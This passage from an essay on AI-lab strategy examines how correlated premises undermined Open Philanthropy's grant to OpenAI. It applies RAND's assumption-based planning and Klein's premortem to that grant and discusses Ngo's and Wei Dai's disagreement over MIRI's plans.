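The arithmetic shows how misleading a long list can be. Suppose four benefits each need influence to last, which has a probability of 0.3, and each also needs some further condition with a probability of 0.6. Each benefit then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Someone who treats the four as independent will put the chance of getting at least one at

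1 − (1 − 0.18)⁴ ≈ 0.55.

But influence either lasts for all four or for none, so the correct figure is

0.3 × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 0.29.

With ten such benefits, the first calculation gives 86% and the second 30%. Adding more benefits can never raise the second figure above 30%.

The average number of benefits is the same in both calculations, 0.72 out of four. A funder who cares only about the average has no reason to mind that the benefits depend on the same premise, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was betting on a long shot. The shared premise is a problem when someone becomes more confident because the list is long. Cluster thinking encourages this because it treats agreement between several perspectives as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but that agreement is weaker evidence when the perspectives all share an assumption.

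Open Philanthropy also left part of its reasoning unexplained, writing that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" on the size of the grant. That fits cluster thinking, since Karnofsky had warned in his essay that the method often leads to decisions whose reasons one cannot fully state. But nobody, including the person deciding, can look for a shared premise in reasons that remain unstated. This makes a cluster harder to check than a chain like the one in Altman's email, which left out three premises that a reader can find in an afternoon.

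### What a cluster thinker would have weighed

In May 2015, a cluster thinker would have noticed first that Altman was comparing only two options, Google alone and Google with a new competitor. Cluster thinkers can choose only from the options they consider, so they need to check whether any are missing. Musk had given $10 million to AI safety research that January, through the Future of Life Institute, and he could have given more. He could also have paid for university research, or spent the money on the regulation that Altman had promised in his email to support.

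There were also reasons to doubt OpenAI itself. Most new laboratories that challenge a rich incumbent achieve little. Bostrom had warned in his book about extra competitors. People are ordinarily suspicious of someone who fears a technology and proposes to build it. But the founders were unusually good at recruiting and raising money, and a new laboratory could train researchers and publish useful science even if it never overtook Google.

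In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have weighed the record of small donors who try to steer rich organisations, its past disagreement with OpenAI about openness, and the fact that two of the technical advisers it relied on worked at OpenAI. In favour of the grant, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI was one of only two organisations that clearly met its criteria, and OpenAI was willing to give it a board seat.

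Whether any of this would have changed the decisions depends on whether a consideration can distinguish good unusual projects from bad ones. "Most ventures like this fail" counts against OpenAI, but equally against every start-up that later succeeded. "Most experts disagree" would have stopped the scaling bet. It also delayed Karnofsky, who first heard the arguments about AI risk in 2007 and, by his own later account, dismissed them largely because so few recognised experts endorsed them. Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the field eight years later. A rule that prevented the OpenAI grant by keeping Open Philanthropy out of AI safety altogether would not be much of an improvement.

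Other considerations distinguish better between strange ideas. One is who would be harmed. If founding OpenAI sped up its rivals, the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision, which is not true of most strange ideas. Another is how soon anyone would discover that a premise was false. This favours the early GPT models, which showed within months whether their premise was true, over a board structure whose first real test might come at the worst possible time.

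With these two considerations in mind, Musk and Altman would probably still have founded something, because both very much wanted to compete with Google, but it might have been a laboratory that did not have to be first. Open Philanthropy might well have made the grant on better terms. So reasoning from one argument does not seem to have been the main fault. Open Philanthropy had a list of arguments, and it failed in the same way because the list rested on an unexamined premise. A single argument with an early test did very well.

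### Finding the premise beforehand

Planners have methods for looking for such premises. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army around 1990. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions, above all the *load-bearing* ones, whose failure would force a major change in the plan.
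2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the period that the plan covers.
3. Choose *signposts*, events that would indicate that a vulnerable assumption is starting to fail.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which make the failure less likely.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for the failure in case it happens anyway.

The psychologist Gary Klein's *premortem*, which he described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, is quicker and helps most with the first two steps. A leader presents the plan and tells the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. Starting with the project's manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until they have recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. The exercise asks everyone to find problems, including people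 who would otherwise keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal.

The evidence for the premortem is thinner than its popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. But the effect in their experiments came from treating the event as certain, not from placing it in the past, and they did not check whether the reasons were correct. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 people a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed pros and cons or criticised it in other ways. Nobody knew whether the plan was any good, so the experiment can't show that their lower confidence was more accurate. The support for assumption-based planning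 comes mostly from the experience of organisations that used it.

Here is how RAND's method might have worked on the OpenAI grant in March 2017, using only what Open Philanthropy could have known.

The partnership depended on the assumptions that Open Philanthropy's influence would last until the important decisions were made, that OpenAI's leaders would continue to share Open Philanthropy's concerns, and that OpenAI would remain among the leading laboratories. If any of these assumptions failed, the partnership would lose most of its purpose.

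OpenAI could obviously lose its lead, and Open Philanthropy planned to keep checking whether it had. Open Philanthropy's influence was at least as vulnerable, because its money would stop after three years and OpenAI had much richer backers. OpenAI had also announced a partnership with Microsoft the previous November, so a large company was already interested.

The signposts are one company committing more than $10 million a year to OpenAI, OpenAI discussing the creation of an entity that can sell shares, and Amodei or Christiano leaving.

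Open Philanthropy could have taken two shaping actions, which are steps to keep a premise from failing. Before signing, it could have asked for the right to name Karnofsky's successor on OpenAI's board. It could also have made the second and third payments depend on how many people worked on safety.

One hedge would be to seek a similar relationship with DeepMind. Another would be to keep a public list of disagreements with OpenAI, so that people don't mistake the grant for a general endorsement.

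The second signpost would have appeared within six months, when the founders began to argue about a for-profit company. Open Philanthropy planned to ask questions each year that were something like signposts, but it did not commit to act on any of the answers. The test for renewal was also loose, requiring that OpenAI be a positive force for reducing risk "and/or" that Open Philanthropy's involvement be helping it to become one.

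This exercise is easier for someone who knows which assumption failed. A team in 2017 might have listed twenty and spent its time on others, such as that AI research would not stall or that Google would not hire away OpenAI's best people. The assumption about influence would surely have been on the list, though perhaps not at the top. OpenAI might also have refused the extra terms, since it could manage without the money. Open Philanthropy would at least have learned from a refusal how much influence it was buying.

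### Ngo's rules and Wei Dai's reply

Both methods examine one organisation's plan at a time. The mistake about timing, in which each person reasons that somebody else would do the work anyway, needs a different remedy. Ngo proposes that people decide as if they were choosing for a much wider group than themselves. When a decision is too specific for that, Ngo proposes that they say in advance which beliefs it depends on, then admit publicly if those beliefs turn out to be false or if they change their minds about what matters.

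Ngo gives several reasons for the first rule. Other people may copy a decision or treat it as the norm for the field, and people who think alike tend to reach the same conclusion independently. He also thinks underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it, because people who underestimate it do more damage than they realise. He compares people who argue about small differences at the margin to a fund manager who admits that the market is a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. The manager may be right, but his buying makes the bubble bigger, and most people who try this fool themselves.

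In the earlier example of five laboratories, Ngo's rule would have each one consider the 25 years lost to all five together, not just the one year lost to its own work. But the right size for the group is unclear. If three of the founders think alike and the other two will go ahead regardless, the right figure is five years. If the group is too wide, the rule blocks everything, since no one could take any job if everyone had to take it. Ngo admits that the rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions, and would rather apply it too often than too rarely.

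The second rule is easier to follow. Ngo wants individuals to make these statements, because when a whole organisation makes one, no one person has to answer for it. He argues, for example, that if Amodei had said publicly that he did not intend Anthropic to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have objected when the company began to push the frontier. As it is, he writes, no employee has publicly resigned over the change. In 2015, Altman could similarly have written that he would reconsider if Google sped up in response to OpenAI.

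*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* questions whether anybody would have enforced such statements, suggesting that attempts to hold leaders accountable might only have revealed that their critics had no power. The commenter from the Prague research group argues that when money and status favor a harmful choice, people's beliefs shift until it seems harmless or even helpful, so they rarely decide to do harm for the reward. Cleverer people find cleverer justifications. He would rather change the incentives than ask for repeated sacrifice. That is sensible, but the way beliefs shift is also a good reason to write one's reasons down early, because a dated statement stays the same when its author's beliefs change.

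Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, thinks Ngo's diagnosis is too narrow. Ngo blames much of what went wrong on bad incentives and the attraction of power, and he criticises Karnofsky for giving little to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which had warned about AI early. Dai replies that humans are very bad at strategy in general, and that MIRI was no exception. For years it planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai argues that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been funding an attempt to do that.

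Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to its stated plan from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction until much later, and a former employee who had told him about recruitment for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by then MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of AI, built for one decisive task. In *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, a participant in a related debate distinguishes the plan from MIRI's public warnings. He thinks there is a good case that the warnings brought AI closer by drawing attention to it, but he also thinks they helped create the field that studies the danger.

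Ngo objects that Dai's scepticism applies to everything and so does little to identify any particular mistake. Dai answers that he uses it only to decide where to look for specific errors. It led him to criticise MIRI's plan when most of its readers supported it, and to be one of the few who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Both decisions went against the opinion of his own circle, and most general sceptics can't point to a similar record, although he too is a selected case.

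Ngo's better defence of MIRI is that its plan would "fail gracefully". The first step was to work out a theory of how intelligent agents reason. That step largely failed, and it produced some mathematics but no new competitor. The defence holds only because MIRI got stuck early. If the theory had succeeded, a handful of people would have gone on to build the most powerful technology in history with nobody to check them, and their argument would have needed a control premise at least as strong as Altman's.
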